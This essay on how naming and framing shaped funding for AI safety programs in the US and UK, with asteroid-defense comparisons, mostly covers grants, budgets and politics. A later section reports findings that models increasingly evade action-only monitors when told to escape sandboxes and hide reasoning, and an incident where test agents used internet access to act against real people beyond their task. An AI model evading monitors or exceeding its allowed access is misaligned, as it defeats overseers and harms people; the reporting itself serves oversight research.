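| Staff removed scientific uses of words such as "black" and "barrier" | 3,514 |
| Staff read 1,461 grants individually and removed 31 | 3,483 |

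Nine in ten NSF grants contained at least one word on the keyword list, which included "biased", "discriminatory", "institutional", "status" and "climate change". Later steps removed some obvious mistakes, such as research on the diversity of black holes, but about 2,050 of the grants on the final list were never read individually. Michigan Public (2025) reports that one grant on the final list had helped middle school students broadcast a solar eclipse to other children.

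"Underrepresented" and "equity" were among the most common matches, partly because NSF used to consider how well a project could draw women, minorities and people with disabilities into science, as The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025) explains. ProPublica points out that NSF has a legal mandate to make science more inclusive, which the Cruz report left out. An engineer who studied how to stop a robot arm from hitting people could therefore help her 2022 application by adding a sentence about recruiting underrepresented students, and the same sentence could put her grant on Cruz's list in 2024.

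The list did not include "safety", "trustworthy", "fairness" or "misinformation". At that point, an AI safety project was at risk mainly because of the other aims in its description.

Cruz's staff also cited a precedent from 2013, when Congress restricted NSF's political science program to projects that the NSF director certified as promoting national security or economic interests. NSF canceled that year's remaining political science grant requests. In 2019 it replaced the program with two others, one of them called Security and Preparedness. Political scientists could still get federal money, but they had to apply under a narrower label, which suggests that other threatened programs might survive the same way.

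### Three terms in one instruction

In early March 2025, NIST sent a revised research agreement to the outside organizations in the AI Safety Institute's consortium. According to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, NIST told scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives.

Researchers who worry about extinction and researchers who study biased lending software have often disagreed about which problem deserves attention, but NIST's instruction grouped their terms together. The institute had included both kinds of work, so an official who disliked one could easily see the other as part of the same political project.

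The word "misinformation" caused the institute a different problem. On 7 March, Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, filed a public records request for messages between the institute's staff and consortium members that contained the word. Such a request costs very little to send, and one careless email could embarrass the whole institute. Press coverage of the theme already had a partisan slant. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that left-leaning American outlets' articles about AI misuse focused on extremist content and the far right, and very few mentioned AI advising terrorists on biological weapons. Republicans who had read those articles could reasonably suspect that a program against AI misinformation was aimed at them.

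### What NSF ended in 2025

On 18 April 2025, NSF announced new priorities and began canceling grants that didn't fit them. The first wave covered about 430 grants worth $328 million, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). Most of the themes were ones Republicans had attacked, such as disinformation and wider access to science. But NSF also canceled work on election security, protecting computer-controlled physical systems, and a scholarship program for cybersecurity students, so security framing evidently didn't save every project. One canceled AI project studied how to reduce bias in medical information, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*.

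By 21 May, NSF had ended more than 1,700 grants. *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025), a notice from AERA, an association of education researchers, counts 800 from the science education directorate and nearly 300 from the social sciences, together almost two-thirds of the total. Lakhani (2025) reported in *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn* that a judge declined in September to halt the termination of more than 1,600 grants worth over $1 billion. The researchers could not appeal within the agency. NSF (2025) told them it was ending awards because its priorities had changed, and did not allege any wrongdoing.

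NSF also told applicants that it had no list of words to avoid. But Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, cite news reports that NSF staff used a list in February 2025 that closely followed the appendix to the Cruz report. The two accounts may describe different months. Many researchers believed there was a list and changed what they wrote. Rohner and colleagues compared economics papers from American universities that depend more and less on federal research money. After early 2025, the probability that a paper used a flagged word in discussing gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points more at the more dependent universities. The drop wasn't confined to papers that acknowledged federal funding, which suggests self-censorship. But the effect was about half as large and not statistically significant when the economists classified authors only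 by their own university.

In March 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, sorted its awards by the role DEI played in them. *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) describes how NIH required projects that didn't support DEI activities to remove "DEI language", after which they could keep their funding. An AI safety project with one sentence about inclusion could presumably have kept its funding by removing that sentence, but a project whose main purpose was fairness could not.

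NIH later began checking applications against at least 235 terms. A lawsuit alleges that the agency chose these terms from words that appeared often in the grants it had terminated. If so, a word like "robustness" could be flagged just because enough terminated projects had used it.

TRAILS, the university institute for trustworthy AI, is the best counterexample. It had NSF money, a broad name and a stated concern for marginalized communities. In July 2025, it described its work as encouraging "tech innovation and competitiveness" through science focused on human rights and human flourishing. It kept the word "trustworthy" and was still awarding grants a year later. TRAILS is only one institute, but it shows that politically vulnerable themes didn't automatically end a program.

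### What the White House kept

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. The plan also recommended a research program on three subjects that matter a great deal to people who fear an AI catastrophe:

- Interpretability, which advocates later added to their April 2026 letter.
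- Control, which safety researchers use for methods that keep a model from doing serious harm even if it is trying to.
- Adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand deliberate attempts to make it fail.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, would lead the program with help from NSF and the US center. The plan's reason for the program is military. Developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model risky to use where lives are at stake. An advocate worried about loss of control could make much the same argument.

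The plan recommends this work without funding it, but it is still good evidence of which themes a hostile administration found acceptable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* describes many of the plan's provisions as part of an emerging bipartisan consensus. The House Science Committee (2026) likewise listed better AI evaluations among the ideas that the plan shares with an earlier report by a bipartisan House task force.

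### Shared fate with a host agency

A small program can also suffer when opponents attack its host agency for unrelated reasons. In February 2025, NIST, which housed the AI Safety Institute, prepared to fire its probationary employees, mostly recent hires. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the cuts would gut the institute. Most of the institute's staff were probationary because it was new, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). The firings were part of a government-wide campaign, so a better name would probably not have protected anyone. Fortune (2025) noted that Lutnick had praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing about three weeks earlier.

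The budget requests are a clearer case of partisan attack. The administration accused NIST of a "radical climate agenda" when it proposed cutting the agency's budget by 28% for fiscal 2026. The accusation had nothing to do with AI testing, but if NIST had spread the cut evenly, the center would have lost about $2.8 million of its $10 million. MeriTalk reported that the request would also have reduced NIST's work on cybersecurity and privacy. An AI testing program might need experts in those fields.

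Congress mostly ignored the accusation. A Republican-chaired House subcommittee proposed giving NIST nearly $123 million more than in 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee rejected the cut and proposed $1.605 billion for NIST, according to its summary of the *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*.

The administration repeated the charge in its request for 2027. *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the House subcommittee this time proposed a smaller cut than the administration had and approved the bill 8 to 6 along party lines. That outcome is hard to attribute to the climate charge, because the Republicans who spoke for the bill stressed investment in science and competition with China. The administration's request would also nearly triple the center's own funding, so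 a program that the president's staff like can escape an attack on its host agency.

Being part of NIST also has an advantage for the AI center. Many of NIST's supporters have never heard of the center, including recipients of NIST earmarks at universities and local projects, but they help it when they defend NIST's budget. A separate agency for AI catastrophe would avoid any dispute over climate lessons, but it would have to find its own supporters.

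The executive branch did much more damage than congressional appropriators. Officials could end grants, rewrite research agreements and rename a center without a vote, while a cut to NIST's budget had to pass both chambers. A broad label may therefore protect a program fairly well in Congress but leave it vulnerable to whoever runs the agency.

### Can AI safety afford a second cause?

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay, raises a similar worry about the people who ask for the money. Its example is a hypothetical astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth. She testifies before Congress and, between appearances, posts constantly about zoning. She may be right about zoning, but people will start to wonder how worried she is about the asteroid.

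The essay accepts that AI safety is political, since its advocates want export controls, licensing and treaties, but it objects to their campaigning publicly on other issues, such as immigration or the Middle East. It proposes that safety organizations take no position on other subjects, that their best-known people keep their views on those subjects private, and that advocates cultivate champions in both parties.

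The main evidence is climate change, which became partisan even though campaigners had a universal message about saving the planet for everyone's children. According to the essay, this happened because fossil fuel companies spent heavily to make climate look like a left-wing cause, the proposed solutions resembled things the left already wanted, and activists took up many other causes. The movement's lack of discipline therefore confirmed what its opponents had been telling Republicans.

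I think the essay is right about the danger but may overrate discipline as a remedy. Of its three reasons, only the last is under the campaigners' control. AI companies and investors have also begun to spend on elections, pledging $200 million in August 2025 to two political groups that would oppose politicians skeptical of AI. Campaigners could not have prevented that by staying silent about zoning. An issue's partisan alignment can also vary by country. One commenter on the essay notes that supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, are split almost evenly on climate action.

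The essay warns that AI safety already looks somewhat left-wing. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, which tried in June 2026 to classify members by their statements and bills, gives this some support. Nearly 70% of the Republicans it covers seemed generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats seemed generally critical. Fewer than 15% of each party held the opposite view. But the reporter moved about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed" after their staff objected, and the count came before the July break-ins. It also measured attitudes to AI in general, and a member can be enthusiastic about AI and still want the government to test it, as Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the center's bill, does.

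Even conservative credentials don't reliably keep a group from being seen as partisan. Humans First campaigns for what it calls an "America First AI policy", and its chair is a longtime Tea Party figure. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that conservative outlets disavowed the group anyway, and that it was accused of being a front aligned with the left.

### Would a narrower label have been safer?

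NIST's March 2025 instruction removed "AI safety" as well as fairness and misinformation, which suggests that avoiding those two topics might not have kept AI safety out of trouble. A month earlier, Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety".

Officials may have disliked "safety" because they associated it with Biden's order and the other causes in it, or because they expected safety rules to slow American companies down. A narrower program could have avoided the problem if the objection was to the association, but if it was to safety rules themselves, the program would have been attacked even sooner, since it would have had nothing besides safety to offer.

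The Action Plan supports the first explanation. The administration recommended research on control and interpretability within five months of removing the word. It did nothing comparable for fairness or misinformation, where it opposed the work as well as the vocabulary. But the center's duties left out loss of control, and in 2026 Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, so at least some of the hostility was directed at the catastrophe argument. Both explanations are probably partly true. Many Republicans had come to equate "safety" with regulation, and dropping fairness would not have changed that.

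The advocates who asked for money for the AI Safety Institute in 2024 could hardly have foreseen all of this. Their letter had 88 signers, including trade associations. A label that both parties accept can become a liability after an election.

### Many reasons or many tasks

Some broad coalitions have won Republican votes. In May 2025, House Republicans passed a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes the coalition that opposed it when it reached the Senate. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wanted to save a new state law that protected children, and seventeen Republican governors defended their states' powers. Unions, left-wing Democrats and religious conservatives joined them. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

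The count overstates their agreement, because the provision was clearly going to lose by then and some senators presumably wanted to be on the winning side. They were also blocking something, which is easier than agreeing on a program. But none of them had to accept anyone else's cause, so Paxton could protect children without supporting unions.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released in March 2026 would ban new data centers until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its economic gains and keep it from raising electricity prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls safety a "very junior partner" in the coalition behind such proposals. Because the bill combines safety with economic demands, a Republican who feared losing control of AI could not support it without also voting for redistribution.

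I'd therefore separate the reasons for supporting a testing program from the tasks it performs. A China hawk, a hospital administrator and someone who fears extinction all have a reason to support testing whether a model can break into a hospital's network, and none of them has to pay for work they oppose. Adding research on misinformation gives Democrats, most of whom already support the program, another reason to like it, but it also gives Republicans a reason to attack it. The addition would be worthwhile only to someone who values that research for its own sake, as many people reasonably do.

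The same problem could soon arise with the parties reversed. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that the Action Plan's demand for "objective" language models could alienate Democrats, and the center's 2027 request includes money to promote AI that protects "American values". Democrats take over the committees in January, and their staff can also search for such terms.

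## How has Britain funded work on severe AI risks?

In February 2025, Britain dropped bias from the duties of its AI testing institute and took the word "safety" out of the institute's name. A few weeks later, NIST told American researchers to take "AI fairness" out of their objectives. But the UK institute has kept studying loss of control and publishing its findings, and its budget is about eight times the US center's.

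### A broad label whose purpose narrowed

In April 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are the large general-purpose AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers promised to help the country "build and adopt" safe AI and to develop its AI capability faster. These promises were broad enough that officials could have kept them while spending most of the money on helping British companies use chatbots.

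In June, Sunak's government chose Ian Hogarth to chair its AI Foundation Model Taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had recently published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and the taskforce would have the same "delegated authority" as the one that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines.

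By September the government had renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, telling the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating systems that could threaten public safety and global security. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) warned that better AI could increase cyber and biological threats, and that without neutral testers the companies would be "marking their own homework". In a second report, Hogarth (2023) wrote that the research team had tripled in size and that 11 partner organizations were working on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behavior by AI.

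The taskforce became a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, on 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Its initial remit covered risks from bias and misinformation to the extreme possibility of humanity losing control of AI.

The program won its money under a broad label, and the catastrophe-relevant share of its work then seems to have grown rather than been diluted. The most likely explanation is that the people in charge wanted that work done. Hogarth's employer had asked for the hard-to-measure tasks that Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect a manager to neglect, and Hogarth probably hired people who wanted to do them. An advocate who expects a sympathetic chair can therefore accept a vaguer label than one who doesn't know who will run the program. But few advocates get to choose, and 2023 was an unusually good year for getting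 a prime minister interested in AI risk.

### What the new name included

Soon after Labour won the July 2024 election, its ministers shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had promised, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, but kept the institute.

On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. Vice President Vance had given his speech against "hand-wringing about safety" three days before, so Kyle may have had the US government in mind. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech",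 according to a government press release quoted in eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*.

Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. That is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of bias, unless the institute had already been doing little about bias. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child abuse. Few people would object to that work, but it doesn't prevent mass casualties, so someone focused on catastrophe would have to consider it a dilution of the institute's focus.

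Each of Kyle's examples involves a human wrongdoer, but a model may evade its operators without one. The government covered this case in a statement to Parliament on the day of his letter, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), warning that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The US center's duties, published four months later, include nothing similar.

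The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT (2025), also linked the institute's "reset" to economic renewal and the benefits of AI. The announcements of one month therefore contained all three kinds of framing.

### Four flat years and a sudden increase

In its research plans, DSIT (2025) gave the institute £66 million for the financial year from April 2025 to March 2026 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The £240 million for those four years was part of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

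The plan meant a 9% cut followed by a freeze, and DSIT described the money as enough to "maintain current operations". Meanwhile, the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative research, would more than double, from £184 million to £400 million. So the institute's funding did not visibly increase at first under the security label, although it might have done worse without the label.

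A year later, on 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. If the government spreads this evenly over the three years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year in total. The money was part of a larger package in the 28 October budget, which Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) describes in more detail.

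| Program | New money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | A laboratory to detect biological threats, plus surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing new AI systems, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
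| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents to improve cyber defenses |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Detecting and responding to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls |
| Cybersecurity for public services | £24 million | Protecting hospitals, schools and local authorities |

The National Agentic Security Unit is the item in the table most relevant to severe risks, because its stated purpose is close to addressing loss of control. Its £40 million is only about 8% of the table's total, but it is several times the US center's annual funding.

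The institute's name can't explain the increase, because it had been the same for twenty months. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the package to the incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, which had put pressure on governments to act. Britain also had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and its chancellor, John Healey, was presenting his first budget. The effects of the incidents and the new leadership are hard to separate, though the incidents probably made the funding easier for the new ministers to justify. The Treasury still led with an economic argument, that Britain would only gain from AI if its infrastructure could withstand AI-enabled threats.

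The UK institute's £60 million is about $80 million at the exchange rate in the Hürriyet report. The US center can receive up to $10 million, and even the $27 million that the White House requested is only about a third of the British sum, though Britain's economy is roughly an eighth the size of America's. If the US center spent a full $10 million on preventing catastrophe, the UK institute would spend less than that only if more than seven-eighths of its money went to other work.

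### What the institute does with the money

The institute's grants are a good place to look for dilution, because it could easily have given them all to projects with commercial uses.

Its Challenge Fund offers £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 each for work such as protecting critical systems and preventing misuse, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. DSIT justified the fund as a way to increase public confidence, economic growth and AI adoption.

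The Alignment Project has a narrower purpose. It funds alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, including when nobody is checking. The institute launched the project in July 2025 with £15 million from the government and outside partners, and offered grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026, new contributions, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, had raised the total to £27 million, and the institute had chosen its first 60 projects. This made a fund named for alignment more than five times as large as the one DSIT promoted with talk of growth, though not all of the £27 million is public money.

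The AI Security Institute's own research also covers loss of control. On 2 December 2026 it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which is about AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers often have a second AI model watch the agent and stop it before it does harm. This monitor may see the agent's actions, the reasoning it writes out as it works, or both. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair its billing software, and the agent starts copying customers' passwords. The copying alone could look like part of the repair, but the agent's written reasoning might show why it is copying them.

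The institute tested new models before their release and found that this kind of monitoring is getting less reliable:

- Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.
- They have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when someone asks them to.
- When testers told them to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

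Because the testers told the models to escape, the last result measures their ability to do so and isn't evidence that they would try unprompted. But a monitor is meant for the case where a model does try, and the institute doesn't think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected. The institute had predicted the general trend in a May report, *Loss of Oversight*.

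Biber's argument about hard-to-measure goals suggests that this research would be among the first work to be dropped, but the institute calls it a priority. Publications are an imperfect guide to spending, though, because they don't show how the £60 million is divided between loss of control, weapons and ordinary crime, and some of the weapons work is presumably secret.

In August 2026 the institute also disclosed a loss-of-control incident of its own, in which AI agents in a cybersecurity test had used their internet access to act against real people, well beyond their task. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most testing around the end of September. A test that counts as security work had produced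 evidence about loss of control, and the same staff had to deal with both. The incident evidently didn't deter the Treasury, which announced the £120 million less than a month after testing resumed.

Ministers now explicitly name loss of control of AI as a risk. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the government considered strengthening a cybersecurity bill to protect hospitals and utilities from risks including "AI loss of control risk".

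### The case against the security name

Some critics of the renaming had concerns other than the neglect of catastrophic risks. AI Now, a research organization often critical of technology companies, objected to the institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. It saw the partnership as a sign that the government was turning toward using advanced AI in defense, just as AI companies were moving into national security work. AI Now argued that advanced AI models have security flaws, so putting them into defense systems could itself endanger the country.

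An institute that helps the armed forces adopt a model may become less willing to publicize the model's faults. The December report is some evidence that this hasn't happened, since its findings are unwelcome to anyone hoping to deploy AI agents. But outsiders can't see the institute's defense work, so they can't rule the problem out.

Another objection is that the institute's 2025 remit excludes bias, which its 2023 remit covered. If a local council used an AI system to flag benefit claims for fraud, and the system wrongly flagged people with foreign names, that problem would now fall outside the remit. A regulator could take over, but it would need technical staff, who are scarce and expensive. The exclusion suits advocates who care only about catastrophe, because it frees up testers and removes a subject that conservatives attack, but it leaves the people whose claims the council rejects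 worse off. Whether the narrower remit was harmful therefore depends a good deal on whether another public body takes over the work on bias.

The institute also depends on the companies it tests, despite having "security" in its name. OpenAI has put money into the Alignment Project, and OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in model credits for the new biosecurity laboratory. Their support makes both programs larger, but it also gives ministers a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

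### A prime minister, a majority and a four-year plan

British institutions probably explain more of the funding gap than the labels do. In Washington, the president requests money and Congress can ignore the request. In Britain, the Treasury negotiates spending limits with each department, and the government asks the House of Commons to approve them. Members of Parliament can vote against a request but can't increase it, and a government with a majority almost never loses. With either label, supporters therefore have to convince only a few ministers and Treasury officials, and in 2023 the prime minister was already convinced.

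Sunak's support also gave the institute a large initial budget, which a plan to "maintain current operations" then preserved. Congress has preserved the US center's $10 million in much the same way. Both budgets were nearly flat before this autumn, and they differ mainly in their starting size. The first sponsor therefore matters a great deal, perhaps more than any later change of wording.

The four-year plan helps too. Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) welcomes it as the first multi-year budget since 2022, because it gives researchers more security and lets them plan. A manager in London who wants to offer a three-year contract next spring has a budget that runs to 2030, while a manager at the US center may be working with stopgap funding that expires in weeks.

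The plan doesn't guarantee funding. DSIT calls its figures a guide and can withdraw money from programs that disappoint it. The Commons still votes on spending every year, and departments revise their requests partway through the year. DSIT's supplementary request for 2025/26 sought 9.8% more day-to-day money than its original one, according to UK Parliament figures. A multi-year plan can also set funding too low. The £60 million a year dates from 2025, before AI agents had broken into any company's systems, and raising it took a separate budget decision.

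Hiring terms also matter, though high pay may not be the main attraction. In 2025 the institute advertised most technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000. The top of that range is about $195,000, close to the usual ceiling on American federal salaries. The institute can offer a large team of specialists and a job that is likely to last at least another year. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) put its technical staff at over a hundred, while the US center's budget supports about 20 people.

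The same concentration of power could destroy the institute quickly. It began as a directorate of DSIT, which Burnham merged with the business department in July 2026 (*Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS*, Civil Service World, 2026). Two months later, ministers admitted that parts of the old department still had not been assigned to a new one (*Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, Koopman, 2026). In December, the institute's website still named DSIT as its parent.

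The institute gained influence in this reorganization. Burnham gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) also names Leung as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and in late November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to the prime minister. But this influence depended on Burnham's goodwill. Prime ministers from both main parties have supported the institute, and it has never operated under one who thought its work was a hoax.

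## Which catastrophe-focused programs outside AI have kept their funding?

For decades, the US government has funded programs whose stated purpose is to guard against a catastrophe. NASA looks for asteroids that could hit the Earth. The Nunn–Lugar program pays to secure and destroy weapons left over from the Soviet Union. Project BioShield buys drugs and vaccines for use after an attack with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The youngest of these programs is 22 years old, while the US AI center is three.

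These three programs show that legislators sometimes pay to prevent a catastrophe, and their budgets show how much funding they lost over time. They can't show that naming a catastrophe usually works, because they were chosen for having survived. The three would look the same whether Congress had started four such programs and dropped one, or started forty and dropped 37.

### An asteroid mandate without money

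In 1998, Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer wide, which are big enough to cause worldwide devastation, according to Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi*. NASA spent only a few million dollars a year on the search and reached the goal by about 2011, because ground-based telescopes can see most objects of that size.

In 2005, Congress set a much harder target of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 meters wide by 2020. NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) describes an asteroid between 50 and 200 meters wide that passed inside the Moon's orbit in June 2020. An impact could have leveled buildings more than 20 kilometers away, and astronomers discovered the asteroid only after it had passed.

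The 2005 law also added asteroid warning to NASA's official purposes, on the grounds that the country's "general welfare and security" required it. This gave asteroid defense a statutory mandate, which the US AI center still lacks. But Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, points out that Congress didn't provide any money for the new target. Casey Dreier works for the Planetary Society, which campaigns for asteroid defense. He calculates that for five years after the law passed, NASA spent less than $4 million a year on the search, less than its headquarters staff spent on travel.

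By September 2014, nine years into the 15 years Congress had allowed, NASA had found about 24% of the asteroids. By April 2025, more than four years after the deadline, it had found about 45%. At that pace, roughly two percentage points a year, NASA would reach 90% in about 2048.

The mandate did eventually help. In 2020, NASA's inspector general cited it in recommending that the agency request enough money to finish the job. NASA agreed, and later committed money to a space telescope designed for it. In 2022, Congress told NASA to give that telescope priority and to report every year until it met the target. The law gave supporters an argument they could still use 15 years later, but until then it led to few asteroid discoveries. If Congress passed Representative Obernolte's bill to establish the AI center but appropriated no extra money, the center would be in much the same position as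 NASA's asteroid search was in 2006.

### How the asteroid budget grew

Dreier's figures, in millions of dollars, show how late the money came.

| Fiscal year | White House request | Received | Share of NASA's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0.02% |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | 0.04% |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 0.11% |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 0.23% |
| 2016 | 50 | 50 | 0.26% |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 | 0.37% |
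| 2019 | 150 | 157 | 0.73% |

The argument for looking for asteroids was the same in 2010 as in 2005. A National Research Council report in early 2010 explained what a bigger budget could achieve, but Dreier thinks the main change was in NASA's plans for astronauts. The Obama administration had canceled a program to return them to the Moon and wanted to send them to an asteroid instead, so NASA needed to find a suitable one. Its 2011 budget request described asteroids as possible "destinations and resources" as well as hazards. The 2014 request doubled the search budget, partly to support the Asteroid Redirect Mission, a plan to drag a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit. SpaceNews also credits that mission with an early boost to the budget.

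This makes asteroid defense a weaker example of catastrophe framing than it first appears. Its legal purpose was to warn of impacts, but its first substantial funding increases came when it was also useful for exploration. Exploration added support without adding many unrelated tasks, because a survey that finds objects to visit also finds objects that might hit Earth.

Dreier reports that the White House had already finalized its 2014 budget request when a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013. The meteor was 18 meters wide, and it exploded with the force of 30 atomic bombs and injured more than 1,000 people. It was a clear focusing event, and it may have helped persuade Congress to approve the full amount requested. But anyone who knew only that the asteroid budget doubled the year after the explosion would give the explosion far too much credit. It would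 be easy to make the same mistake about the AI center, whose $27 million request came before the break-ins of July 2026.

Local interests produced the next increase. The Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) was a spacecraft designed to crash into an asteroid and change its orbit. Congress began funding it in fiscal 2017, two years before NASA formally proposed the mission. Dreier attributes this to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed DART and had no other planetary mission to build after its current one. DART hit its target in September 2022 and changed the asteroid's orbit, so the program's supporters can now cite a successful test as well as the danger of an impact.

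An asteroid search protects everyone equally, so in Weingast's model no legislator has a particular reason to sponsor it. The DART mission supplied that reason by creating jobs in a particular state. An AI testing program could do the same by putting a laboratory in the district of a legislator on an appropriations committee, but it would then have to recruit scarce specialists willing to live there.

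In fiscal 2018, NASA renamed the program "Planetary Defense" and gave it a more prominent place in the budget. The old name, "NEO Observations", referred to near-Earth objects but didn't mention preventing impacts. The program's budget doubled a year after the renaming, mostly because of DART. It had already grown from $4 million to $50 million under the old name.

Most of the program's growth has gone to spacecraft. The part that pays for ground-based telescopes, orbit calculations and studies of how to deflect an asteroid had $41 million in fiscal 2025, about the same as the whole program in 2014. As of May 2025, only one full-time civil servant in the office oversaw that work, with help from a contractor.

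### The delays to NEO Surveyor

NASA hopes to meet the 2005 target with a telescope called NEO Surveyor. It will detect asteroids by their heat, so it can find ones that reflect little light, and it can look closer to the Sun than ground-based telescopes can. In May 2021, NASA expected it to cost just under $1 billion and launch in the first half of 2026.

The delays that followed were probably the worst setback to asteroid defense since its budget began to grow. NASA needed $174.2 million for the telescope in fiscal 2023 but received only $90 million. *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* reports that the administration proposed a two-year delay just as the National Academies strongly endorsed the mission in their ten-year plan for planetary science. NASA now expects to launch it by June 2028 at a cost of $1.6 billion. The inspector general blames funding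 constraints for the increase of about $600 million, which is far more than the $84 million held back in fiscal 2023.

Hardly anyone opposed finding asteroids. The inspector general cites a 2023 Pew survey in which six in ten Americans called monitoring them a top priority for NASA. The program's trouble came from within NASA, where asteroid defense competes with missions that scientists choose for what they might discover. A search that mostly confirms no asteroid will hit Earth is less exciting than a mission to Venus. Some planetary scientists also didn't consider such applied work valuable, according to an advisory group that the inspector general cites. A catastrophe-focused team at NIST could lose out to quantum research in the same way, even if no politician opposed it.

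Asteroid defense has done better in the recent fights over NASA's budget. In May 2025, some House members worried that the Trump administration's plan to cut NASA science by 47% would make dangerous asteroids harder to track, according to Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder*. Earlier that year, astronomers had briefly put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 above 1%. Despite its proposed cuts elsewhere, the administration wanted $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor, and Congress provided $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*.

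The administration's request for 2027 would cut NASA science by 46%. Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, counts 53 missions that would probably end, but NEO Surveyor isn't one of them. The White House may not have spared it because it protects people, since the request also funds two missions that don't, a space telescope for astrophysics and a drone that will explore a moon of Saturn. All three are close to launch, when canceling a mission wastes the most money.

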